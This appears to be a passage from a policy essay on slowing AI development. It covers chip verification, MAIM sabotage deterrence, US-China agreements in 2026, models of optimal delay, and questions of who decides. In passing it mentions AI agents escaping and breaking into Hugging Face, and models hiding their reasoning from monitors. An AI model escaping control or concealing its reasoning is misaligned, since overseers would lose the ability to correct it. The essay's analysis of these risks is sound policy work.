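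Smuggled chips also need electricity. With cooling, 140,000 of them would use roughly 200 megawatts, and satellites can spot a site that large and the power lines that feed it. Spread across a hundred sites, the same chips would use 2 megawatts at each, about as much as a large hospital. Companies already train models across several data centres joined by fast private links, but training across a hundred small ones on ordinary connections would be much slower. A smuggler who hid the chips this way would therefore lose time and computing power, though better methods for training on scattered chips would reduce that loss.

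Inspectors must also learn what the declared chips are doing, and in 2023 Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard, proposed a method. Each chip would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model it was training, and the owner would keep a record of the whole run. Inspectors would pick fingerprints at random, repeat a small part of the training on computers they trusted, and see whether the results matched. They would not have to check every fingerprint. If 1% of the fingerprints came from a forbidden run, 300 random checks would find at least one about 95% of the time, because the chance of missing every time is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

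This would work only for chips that inspectors know about, and no rival governments have yet used anything like it on each other. The inspections could also reveal trade or military secrets. Hatz describes a study by Jeffrey Ding of how the United States cooperated on nuclear safety with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Ding found that sharing complex safety technology took close technical cooperation and a lot of trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information. Inspectors in a rival's data centre would face the same difficulty.

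Even good inspections would probably miss several activities. Researchers could find more efficient training methods with pencil, paper and a few chips. A company could use a permitted model to do forbidden research, and thieves could copy the weights of a finished model. Testing the models would not solve this problem, because assessments of AI capabilities are imprecise and often inaccurate, as Rendall and colleagues note. An agreement to limit the largest training runs looks checkable in the near future if both governments want it to be, but nobody has shown how to check an agreement to stop AI research.

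Export controls also complicate verification. Amodei wants the US to coordinate with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". But the controls encourage China to make its own chips, and if it succeeds, inspectors will no longer be able to count most of the world's advanced chips by watching a few suppliers outside China.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Countries that cannot agree to hold back might still deter each other from going ahead. Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang proposed this in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one country tried to dominate the others through superintelligence, its rivals would disable the project, so no country would expect such an attempt to succeed.

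The rivals could start with spying, then secretly corrupt a training run or damage its equipment. If that failed, they could openly attack the data centre's computers or power supply and, as a last resort, bomb the building. Hendrycks and his co-authors think that the major powers are already vulnerable to such attacks. To make the threat more stable, they want governments to explain in advance how they would escalate, and to build large data centres away from cities.

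MAIM is appealing because it needs no treaty or trust. It also exploits a real weakness, since large data centres are hard to hide and need a steady supply of electricity. But the comparison with nuclear deterrence fails because of timing. Nuclear retaliation follows an unmistakable attack, whereas under MAIM a government has to strike before the rival's project succeeds, relying on what its spies believe the rival's computers are doing.

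If spies recognised half of all dangerous projects in time, and sabotage then worked 70% of the time, only 35% of the projects would be stopped. A government that thought superintelligence would let it dominate the world might well accept those odds. It could improve them by hiding the project, spreading it across several sites or putting it underground. A country could also make a dangerous advance through better software, without building anything new for a satellite to see.

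It is also unclear what level of AI development would trigger a response under mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). David Abecassis of MIRI argued in 2025 that deterrence would need clear limits set well short of superintelligence, so that a government could notice a violation and still have time to respond. That would make MAIM much more like a treaty, because both sides would have to agree on what counts as a violation and let each other check for violations.

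Past sabotage has delayed the programmes it targeted without ending them. The Stuxnet computer virus wrecked about a thousand Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2009 without starting a war, but Iran replaced them. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, and Iraq then put more effort into a secret weapons programme. Neither Iran nor Iraq had nuclear weapons to retaliate with, but China and the United States do, so an attack on a data centre in either country could start a war worse than the danger it was meant to prevent.

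Seth Baum and his colleagues draw the opposite lesson from nuclear deterrence in a 2022 paper that Hatz cites. They suggest that countries could threaten to retaliate against attacks on essential AI infrastructure, which would let rival AI powers coexist fairly peacefully. That threat would also protect a dangerous project, so a government cannot rely fully on both this idea and MAIM. MAIM works best as a reason for China and the US to negotiate, since each can plausibly hurt the other's AI industry, but it is too unreliable to replace an agreement.

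### What the United States and China had agreed by late 2026

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the two governments agreed to a new round of AI safety talks, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). The first talks took place in September as part of trade negotiations, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026) reported. The American side proposed a system for the two governments to alert each other to AI incidents that threatened national security.

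When Xi visited Washington later that month, the two countries agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and to continue the talks, with the next round due in November. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their armed forces, according to Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

The US and Chinese governments described their deal in different words. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for all AI. But the Chinese government's statement uses "AI" throughout, as quoted alongside the American one in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026). The White House did not define an "incident". In mid-November, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (EconoTimes,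 2026) found no public statement of who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same sentence he said that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", a much narrower promise. A week later, Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the agreement would work. A rule that a human must be "involved" could mean that an officer studies each target, or that he presses a button when the computer prompts him.

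*US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (BigGo Finance, 2026) reports that the leaders agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. Trump said they had discussed superintelligence with great interest but had not discussed a definition. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in other countries. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists chips and export controls among the big disputes that remained.

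None of the publicly announced agreements limits the training of more capable AI or lets either country inspect the other. The incident channel could still be valuable, because if a swarm of AI agents escaped from an American company and attacked Chinese hospitals, a quick warning might persuade Beijing that it was an accident. Amodei applauded the White House for setting up the channel and encouraging further cooperation. But Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", so at least part of the administration sees these steps as the limit of cooperation.

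According to Hatz, Benjamin Boudreaux and his colleagues argue that the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and saw a shared interest in limiting the weapons. They doubt that a similar agreement on AI is likely until the major powers share an understanding of what a stable balance would look like. The US and China could take a more modest step before then. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026, roughly "What the US–China AI dialogue should discuss next"), Gilad Abiri proposes that the two countries discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, with tariff cuts and the trade truce still to settle.

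## What a delay would gain and cost

Even if governments could enforce a delay, it would be worthwhile only if it did more good than harm. A delay would give people time to make AI safer, but it would also postpone whatever cures and wealth AI would bring, and people who died in the meantime would never get them. With some simplifying assumptions, one calculation can compare the gain with the loss.

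### One more year for people alive now

Suppose a developer could launch a superintelligence today, with a 20% chance that it kills everyone and an 80% chance that it cures ageing and nearly all disease. If each year of safety work lowered the risk by a tenth, a one-year delay would reduce it to 18%. About 62 million people die every year, roughly 0.75% of the world's population.

If the developer launches now, an average of 800 of every 1,000 people alive today will get the benefits. If the developer waits a year, seven or eight of the 1,000 die first, and 82% of the rest survive the launch, which leaves 814. Waiting therefore saves 14 people in every 1,000, or about 115 million worldwide.

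In general, waiting another year is worthwhile if

*p*₀ − *p*₁ > *d* × (1 − *p*₁)

where *p*₀ is the risk now, *p*₁ is the risk a year later, and *d* is the share of people who die in that year. As the risk gets smaller, cutting it by another tenth achieves less, but about as many people still die each year:

| Risk now | Risk in a year | Survivors per 1,000 if launched now | Survivors per 1,000 after waiting a year |
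|--|--|--|--|
| 20% | 18% | 800 | 814 |
| 10% | 9% | 900 | 903 |
| 7% | 6.3% | 930 | 930 |
| 2% | 1.8% | 980 | 975 |

If the risk starts at 20%, the developer should wait about ten years and launch when it has fallen to about 7%. This answer depends heavily on how quickly safety work lowers the risk, which nobody knows. If the risk fell by only a fiftieth each year, from 20% to 19.6% in the first year, the developer should launch at once, because more people would die waiting than the extra safety would save.

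### Bostrom's model

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) does a fuller version of this calculation in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counting years of life instead of people. He considers only people who already exist. He assumes they would live another 40 years on average without superintelligence and about 1,400 with it, which is the average if everyone always had the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old.

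If the only choice were to launch superintelligence now or never, launching would increase people's life expectancy as long as the chance of extinction was below 97%. A 3% chance of living 1,400 years gives an average of 42 years, slightly more than the roughly 40 years people would otherwise have left. The 97% limit depends largely on the assumed lifespan, and would fall to 33% if superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives.

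Bostrom then allows for waiting. These are some of the best delays he calculates:

| Yearly cut in the risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% of the remaining risk | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
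| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

A long delay makes the most sense when safety work progresses at a moderate rate. Waiting is pointless if the work achieves almost nothing, and a short wait is enough if it achieves a lot quickly.

For a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year, Bostrom gets a delay of eight months, whereas the simple calculation gave about ten years. They differ mainly because he gives everyone a 2.5% chance of dying each year, which produces an average of 40 remaining years. In reality only about 0.75% of people die in a year, because most are still fairly young. With the real death rate, his own formula also gives roughly a decade. His short delays therefore depend partly on a convenient assumption that sets the death rate at the start of a delay more than three times too high.

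If people value each future year 3% less than the one before, the best delay grows from eight months to 2.6 years, because distant centuries of life count for less. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good, the best choice is to launch immediately.

The best date also differs between people. Someone who is 85 or seriously ill may not survive a ten-year delay, while a healthy 20-year-old probably will. Bostrom thinks giving extra weight to the worst-off would shorten the best delay, since many of them are old, sick or poor and have less to lose.

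In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a critic objected that counting people's own life-years leaves out their wish for their children to be happy and for the world not to end. A defender replied that concern for children favours waiting but concern for elderly parents favours hurrying. That answers only part of the objection, because many parents would refuse to take a risk with their children's lives that they might take with their own.

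### If future generations count

The calculation changes a great deal if people not yet born matter as much as people alive now. Extinction would prevent all of their lives, while a delay would only postpone them. If humanity could otherwise flourish for a billion years, one percentage point of extinction risk is as bad as ten million years of delay. Bostrom himself made this argument in 2003.

The best delay is still finite, because something else could destroy civilisation first. Suppose nuclear war, engineered diseases and other dangers together have a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing so each year, and a successful superintelligence would remove them. The 1 in 1,000 figure then replaces the death rate in the rule above. If the AI risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth of its value each year, the best time to launch is about 29 years away, when the risk is just under 1%.

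In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) weighs the same two dangers. He was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also found that people who care mainly about their own survival should accept more risk than humanity should, so sharing safety techniques could backfire. For example, a self-interested leader might refuse to launch AGI at a 30% risk but go ahead once a new technique had cut the risk to 15%, even though humanity would do better to wait for 1%.

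Grace thinks stopping dangerous AI soon is far more important than avoiding overregulation, whose possible harm she considers tiny by comparison. She is probably right if future generations count and the risk is several percent, but she may be wrong for an 85-year-old who counts only people alive now.

### Jones on growth and extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones asked how long a society should use AI that makes it richer but could destroy it. In his simplest example, each year of using AI raises incomes by 10% and carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. Society can stop using AI at any time, which ends both the income growth and the danger.

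At first, a year of life is worth about six times what a person spends in a year. A 1% risk of losing it therefore costs the equivalent of 6% of yearly spending, less than the 10% gain, so society continues. As people get richer, extra money matters less to them and staying alive matters more. Society should stop when a year of life is worth ten times yearly spending. How soon this happens depends on how quickly extra money loses its value:

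| Value of each doubling of income | Years of using AI | Final income compared with today | Total risk of extinction |
|--|--|--|--|
| The same as the last doubling | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| Half as much as the last | 4.5 | 1.6 times | 4% |
| A quarter as much as the last | 2.4 | 1.3 times | 2% |

A technical assumption about the value of money therefore changes the conclusion from accepting a one in three chance of extinction to stopping within a few years. Economists disagree about which row best describes people, though many estimates are closer to the second row than the first.

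Jones also considers AI that helps people live longer. Bostrom notes that this prospect greatly increases the risk people should accept, because each extra year of life loses value more slowly than each extra dollar does. In both models, therefore, most of the case for hurrying comes from longer lives rather than higher incomes, and it is much weaker if narrower AI could provide the cures that extend life.

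The danger in Jones's basic example never falls, so the example can't show how long to wait for safety research. Houlden (2024) extended the model to include what society can gain during a pause, both from safety progress and from economic growth without AI.

### Learning before adopting

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, models how companies in many industries decide when to replace an old technology with a more productive new one. The new technology might turn out to be dangerous, and an industry that has adopted it may be unable to switch back.

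Society learns about the danger by watching whether a disaster happens. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a technology is dangerous, and that a dangerous technology has a 10% chance of causing a disaster in any given year. After ten years without a disaster, the chance that it is dangerous falls to about 8%. The best policy is therefore usually to adopt the technology slowly at first and speed up later, starting with industries where a failure would do little damage.

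They also find that faster growth can be a reason to adopt more slowly. This result depends on the possible damage being large and growing with the technology's productivity, and on some industries being unable to switch back after adopting it. Faster growth then means larger possible losses later, so waiting a little longer to learn about the danger is worth more than the early profits. Companies left to themselves adopt too fast because other people bear part of the damage.

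The model fits the spread of AI through hospitals and banks better than it fits the training of a superintelligence. Watching for disasters works only if people survive the first one, and ten years without a disaster from weak systems may provide little evidence about a much stronger one. Limiting adoption also does not stop an AI system from escaping while its developer is still testing it.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models how a company divides its computing power among customers, safety research and research into stronger AI. In the model, moving computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the danger is lower to begin with. Also moving some from research into stronger AI lowers the chance by at most one more percentage point.

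This suggests that companies could make AI safer without slowing it down much. But Gan also limits how long any capability may be delayed, so we can't conclude from the model that a long delay would be useless. The result depends on how much safety an extra hour of computing adds, which nobody has measured. Even the improved 14% is far above the roughly 7% at which the simple calculation favours launching.

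### What the time would be for

All of these figures depend on people using the time well. In 2023 Amodei saw nothing useful to do with a pause, but he now calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong.

Some safety research needs stronger models. Researchers can't fully test a method for monitoring a system that hides its reasoning very well until they have such a system. Stronger models could also do more of the research. The agents in Anthropic's April experiment found a method that did not carry over cleanly to full-size models, and better agents might find methods that do.

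Other work needs mainly time and people. Researchers can study why agents broke into Hugging Face, look for ways to monitor models without relying on the models' written reasoning, and improve tools for seeing what happens inside a model. Engineers can build better containment and protect model weights from theft. None of this requires a more capable model than companies already have, though the results might not apply to later models.

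Governments need time for work that better models can't easily speed up. Legislators have to agree on a law, an agency has to hire and train inspectors, and the US and China have to negotiate and then test ways of checking on each other. A six-month pause would be too short for most of this. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) think that even a year's delay would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover. They want governments to spend the year setting up a longer-lasting system of control.

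Bostrom suggests moving quickly to AGI and then pausing, because he expects safety work to progress fastest just after developers have built AGI, when they can study the real system and use its help. In one of his examples, safety work then cuts the risk at a rate of 70% a year for about four months and 25% a year for the next twelve months, nearly halving it in total. Over the following five years, safety work cuts the risk by only 5% a year, removing less than a quarter of what remains. If AGI is five years away and the risk today is 20%, he finds that the best pause after reaching AGI is about nine months.

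He also considers basing the length of the wait on test results instead of setting a date in advance. In one of his examples, this raises the average wait from a year and a half to three years and lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. The tests help only if the people in charge are willing to wait when a system fails a test.

A pause just after AGI may give the most safety per month, but would also be the hardest to arrange. The leading developer would have the most to gain from continuing, and its rivals might be only months behind. An unreleased system could still escape or do dangerous research inside the company. If governments have no inspectors or agreements ready by then, a plan to hurry now and pause later could fail to produce the pause.

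### How a delay could backfire

Less careful developers might catch up during a delay. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, thinks this danger is smaller than it seems, because America's main advantage over China is having about nine times as much AI computing power, rather than a few months' lead in research. Chinese researchers could copy discoveries during a slowdown but not the chips, which become more valuable as AI does more of the work. Parrack considers ways this advantage could fail, such as China pooling its chips when American companies can't, or export controls breaking down.

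American restraint could also slow China directly. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) points out that Chinese companies would have weaker American models to steal or to "distil" (train their own models on the American models' answers). This is a good reason to doubt that China would keep its usual pace. But America's larger stock of chips would protect its power better than it would protect humanity, because a Chinese company with one ninth of the computing power could still build a system that nobody could control, just somewhat later.

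Chips could also pile up during a pause, a problem researchers call a *compute overhang*. Suppose governments banned larger training runs for three years but didn't limit chips or research. Suppose also that the largest run a company could afford grew 2.5-fold a year, in line with recent chip sales, and that better methods kept cutting the computation needed for the same result by a factor of three each year. The first run after the ban could then have about 420 times the effective computing power of the last one before it.

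AI would still be no more capable at that point than it would have been without a ban. The danger is that developers would advance in one step instead of three steps of about 7.5-fold each, with no intermediate models to learn from. The public would also have had less time to adapt.

To reduce the jump, governments could restrict chips and research during the pause, as MIRI's draft treaty does, or raise the limit gradually afterwards. Raising it threefold every six months would spread the 420-fold jump over nearly three years. A gradual increase works only if governments keep enforcing the limit after they have lost patience with the pause. A short pause on one stage of training creates little overhang, so the objection applies mostly to long bans that leave everything else unrestricted.

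The time could also be wasted. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* lists more than a dozen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. If a pause comes too early and achieves nothing, people may refuse a later one that would have helped. Companies might spend the pause on paperwork that doesn't improve safety. An exemption for national security could push research into secret military projects, with less public oversight and perhaps less competent safety work. A temporary ban could also become permanent, which wolajacy fears would happen if investors left.

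These possibilities come without probabilities, and a long list of them is not by itself a reason to continue. Some also apply to going ahead, since governments may well militarise AI during a race. But the list does show that the calculation for a perfect delay makes a real one look better than it would be. If a badly designed pause left the risk unchanged for a year, everyone who died of a curable disease in that year would have lost their chance of a cure without any gain in safety.

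### Six weeks or twelve years

Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay is the clearest real example so far. Lifland's median estimate is that it will postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low.

The effect is small mainly because the rest of the research continues. Anthropic's staff can still run experiments, improve existing models and find better training methods. When pretraining starts in January, they can use what they have learned, so the new model may come later but be better than one started in November. Developers also make a lot of progress outside pretraining. OpenAI's Pachocki has proposed limits based on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) reports that he names advances outside pretraining as one of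 the proposal's weaknesses.

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland can both be right, because Anthropic could lose customers by releasing a model six weeks later even if the delay hardly changes when AI becomes dangerous. Amodei also wanted the time to improve the company's security and alignment, and those improvements could be worth making even if the pause didn't delay dangerous capabilities at all.

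Measures that slow the research itself do much more. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic waited even 14 days before using each new model for research, and kept this rule throughout the period of rapid progress, the effect would be larger than that of the six-week delay. Larsen and Dean propose capping the share of computing power that companies may use to make AI more capable. The company in their example uses 64% for this, and the cap would be 15% from January 2027. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) would ideally combine the two measures, because a cap slows research immediately and a waiting period has more effect in the long run.

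The most ambitious plan from the AI Futures Project is international. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that it would delay superintelligence until 2040.

| Measure | Estimated or intended delay |
|--|--|
| Anthropic starts pretraining six weeks late | 2 to 3 days |
| A 14-day wait before using each new model for AI research | About 2 weeks until AI can do all AI research, and 4 weeks until it can do nearly all office work |
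| A 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months, and 3.5 to 5 months |
| A 15% cap on computing power for making AI more capable | About a year until the intelligence explosion |
| International slowdown | Superintelligence in 2040 |

The first four rows are forecasts from one group that favours slowing down, and they measure delays to somewhat different milestones. The last row is a goal that would require the US and China to cooperate for more than a decade. Still, the differences are so large that moderate errors would not change the order. A coordinated slowdown can last much longer because no participant has to worry about the others overtaking it.

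It would also mean more deaths. If superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2028, about 700 million people now alive would die before it arrived in 2040. Starting from a 20% risk, the delay would be worthwhile for people alive today only if it brought the risk below about 12%. Cutting the risk by a tenth each year for twelve years would bring it to 5.6%, well below that threshold. Cutting it by a fiftieth each year would leave it at 15.7%, and the delay would do them more harm than good. If future generations count and other dangers have a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending civilisation each year, the same delay would need to lower the risk by just under one percentage point to be worthwhile.

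## Who would decide, and how

Any delay needs somebody with the power to impose it. People who say society must decide whether to proceed with AI could mean that AI companies, a president, a legislature, an international body or the voters should decide. These differ a lot in what they can stop.

| | What it can decide | What it can enforce | Main limit |
|--|--|--|--|
| AI company | Whether to train, use or release its own next model | Everything its own staff and chips do | It has no power over competitors |
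| US president | How agencies use existing laws on exports, contracts and security | Withdrawal of an American company's model, within hours | Courts or the next president can reverse the order |
| US Congress | Whether anyone needs permission to train or release a model | Licences, fines and prison sentences | It is slow, and its laws have limited force abroad |
| International body | Shared standards, or a treaty if governments sign one | Very little without its members' help | The US and China can each veto binding action by the UN Security Council |
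| The public, by vote or citizens' assembly | Any question a government agrees to ask | Nothing directly | A government has to carry out the answer |

A company can stop all of its own AI development, but not anyone else's. Congress comes closest to being able to decide for a whole country, and it has done something similar with nuclear power. In 1946 it gave the federal government a monopoly over nuclear reactors and their fuel, and in 1954 it let private companies build reactors under licence.

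Voters have also stopped a technology. In a November 1978 referendum, 50.5% of Austrian voters opposed switching on a finished nuclear power station at Zwentendorf, and the plant has never run. Austria's government could carry out that decision alone, but an American vote against superintelligence would not bind Chinese developers. The US Constitution also does not provide for national referendums.

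A citizens' assembly gives ordinary people time to study a question before they answer it. In 2016 and 2017, 99 randomly chosen Irish citizens spent five weekends on the country's abortion law and recommended liberalising it. Voters agreed by 66% to 34% in a 2018 referendum. An assembly on AI could question Yudkowsky one weekend and Narayanan the next. It would need to work faster than the Irish one, though, because AI models might change considerably between its first and last meetings.

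### Who decides at the end of 2026

Companies still decide for themselves when to train a more capable model. The US government has become involved mainly later, when a company wants to release it. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examine new models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026).

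Trump then delayed an executive order on the subject because he didn't want to threaten America's lead over China (Axios, *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*, 2026). On 2 June he signed a slimmed-down version, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Under this order, the director of the National Security Agency decides whether a model is good enough at hacking to count as a "covered frontier model". Its developer can then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners. The order expressly does not authorise a compulsory licence for the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of AI models.

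On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models for everyone. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls this the first use of export controls to limit access to an AI model. The legal basis was plausible but untested. Export law clearly covers a model's weights, but the weights stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer abroad uses the model.

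David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could make a cyberweapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the partner had found a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find. The partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so the government seems to have depended on one AI company for its evidence against another.

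On 26 June the government let Anthropic give Mythos to selected American companies and agencies. It lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June, and Fable was back in public use the next day, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* describes the directive as the "mandatory preclearance regime" that the June order had disclaimed.

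The voluntary process is hard to judge because its rules are secret. The administration reportedly finished them in early August, according to the Center for American Progress, but did not publish them. On 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) released a coalition letter asking Trump to publish them. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted in October that outsiders still did not know which models the rules covered or whether developers could also share those models with foreign governments. *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (Heath, 2026) had objected in June that the order relied on broad executive discretion and tried to bypass ordinary rulemaking.

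The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six companies signed on 29 September, covers training. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four layers of control. A company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and independent board members make sure the company fixes any problems. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

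In early December the companies agreed to form their internal teams, hire their auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards in place, and they aim to have held a board committee meeting to review compliance. But Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

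None of these measures addresses whether AI development should proceed. The executive order concerns access before release, and the June letter concerned who could use two finished models. While those models were offline, Anthropic could still train their successors, though its foreign staff could not use them. The accord could reveal that a company's controls are failing, but it sets no level of danger at which the company must stop. Chatham House points out that restricting models just before release does not slow frontier development.

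The June letter showed that the US government can take a leading model offline in an evening, at least when an American company runs it on its own servers. Congress has not settled when the government should do this. A federal bill, the Office of Rep. Obernolte's *The Great American AI Act* (2026), has been in draft since June. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) warned about a weakness in another proposed framework, under which CAISI would have to test every frontier model but could not block any of them, and developers could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. A vote on the bill by Sanders and Casar, by contrast, would be a vote on whether to build superintelligence.

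### What surveys show

In surveys from 2025, people in the US and Britain strongly favoured caution. The questions below are paraphrased.

| Survey | Sample | Question | Result |
|--|--|--|--|
| Gallup, with the Special Competitive Studies Project, April–May 2025 | 3,128 US adults | Should the government keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or develop AI as fast as possible even with fewer rules? | 80% keep the rules, 9% go faster, 11% unsure |
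| Future of Life Institute, September–October 2025 | 2,000 US adults | How should developers proceed with superhuman AI? | 64% not until it is proven safe and controllable, or never. 5% wanted fast, unregulated development |
| YouGov for the campaign group ControlAI, January 2025 | 2,344 British adults | Should the law ban the development of smarter-than-human AI? | 60% yes |
| Pew Research Center, published April 2025 | 5,410 US adults | Are you more worried that the government will go too far in regulating AI, or not far enough? | 58% not far enough, 21% too far |

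Although the Future of Life Institute and ControlAI campaign against superintelligence, Gallup and Pew do not, and their results lean the same way. But the surveys do not show majority support in the US for a halt. Someone who cares mostly about data privacy could choose Gallup's first answer. The 64% combines people who would never allow superhuman AI with people who would allow it once it was safe, a view Amodei might well share.

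Public support for a pause in AI research varies noticeably with the wording of the question. In 2023 YouGov found that 58–61% of Americans supported a pause on some AI research, depending on how it asked. The research organisation Rethink Priorities used a question it considered more neutral and estimated 51% support, with 25% opposed. Most people had probably not thought much about the subject before being asked, so small changes in wording could shift their answers either way.

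Competition with China also makes the answers harder to interpret. In the same Gallup survey, 79% said it was important for the US to have more advanced AI than other countries. If everyone answered both questions, at least 59% wanted both an American lead and rules that might slow AI down. In 2024 the AI Policy Institute, which favours stronger regulation, asked Americans to choose between a "careful controlled approach" and moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. Three quarters of both Democrats and Republicans chose caution. But the institute had described caution as keeping dangerous tools away from terrorists and foreign adversaries, so people worried about America's enemies also had a reason to choose it.

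Bessent uses China as a reason to speed up AI development. A fairer test of public opinion would ask half the sample whether the US should stop if China stopped too, and the other half whether it should stop even if China continued. The difference between their answers would show how much of the public's caution depends on Chinese cooperation.

Few people in 2025 seem to have cared enough about AI to base their vote on it. When Gallup asks Americans to name the country's most important problem in their own words, advances in technology usually make up about 1% of answers or less. A politician can safely ignore an 80% majority on an issue that decides almost nobody's vote. The surveys predate the break-ins and resignations of 2026, so opinions and their importance to voters may have changed since.

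The Statement on Superintelligence would lift its prohibition only with strong public support. Whoever writes the question put to the public could easily move the result by ten points, so a law that used this condition would need to set the wording and the required majority in advance.

### Should companies set the pace?

Dave Karpf, who studies media and politics at George Washington University, thinks AI companies should not make this decision. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he accepts that Amodei means what he says, but argues that his worries come second to Anthropic's commercial ambitions and that his proposals all benefit Anthropic. For example, a rule that made every company adopt tests Anthropic already runs would cost its competitors more. In the British survey, only 9% of people trusted technology chief executives to act in the public interest when discussing AI regulation.

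Karpf's best example is the embedded evaluators. The bank supervisors whom Amodei cites as a precedent work inside banks because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000. An evaluator who sits beside Anthropic's engineers, has the same skills and earns a fifth as much will eventually apply for a job there. If the industry pays evaluators competitively, they depend on the companies they are judging. He compares this to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books while earning large fees from Enron.

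The main reply is that only the companies know enough to act in time. Amodei notes in his June essay that regulators often lack the information they need to make complicated trade-offs. OpenAI shut down its compromised training service in July because its own staff had found the problem, and a government inspector might not have heard about it for weeks. The Commerce Department's letter also counts against quick decisions by officials, since the two sides could not agree on what the tester had found.

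Companies therefore need to be able to stop a model immediately without asking anyone. But that doesn't mean they should decide how much danger everyone else must accept. An airline pilot can abandon a take-off, but a public agency decides whether the aircraft is fit to carry passengers. The companies' knowledge is a reason to require them to share it, and to pay enough to attract public inspectors who can understand it.

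Karpf goes too far when he says that Amodei wants to trust the industry to regulate itself. Three months earlier, Amodei had proposed rules based on those of the Federal Aviation Administration. They would require outside testing and let the government block a model for specific dangers, such as helping people make biological weapons. His November outline would also require embedded evaluators. That meets part of Karpf's objection, but a law would still have to specify who pays the evaluators and whether they may later work for the companies they inspected.

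### Preparing the decision beforehand

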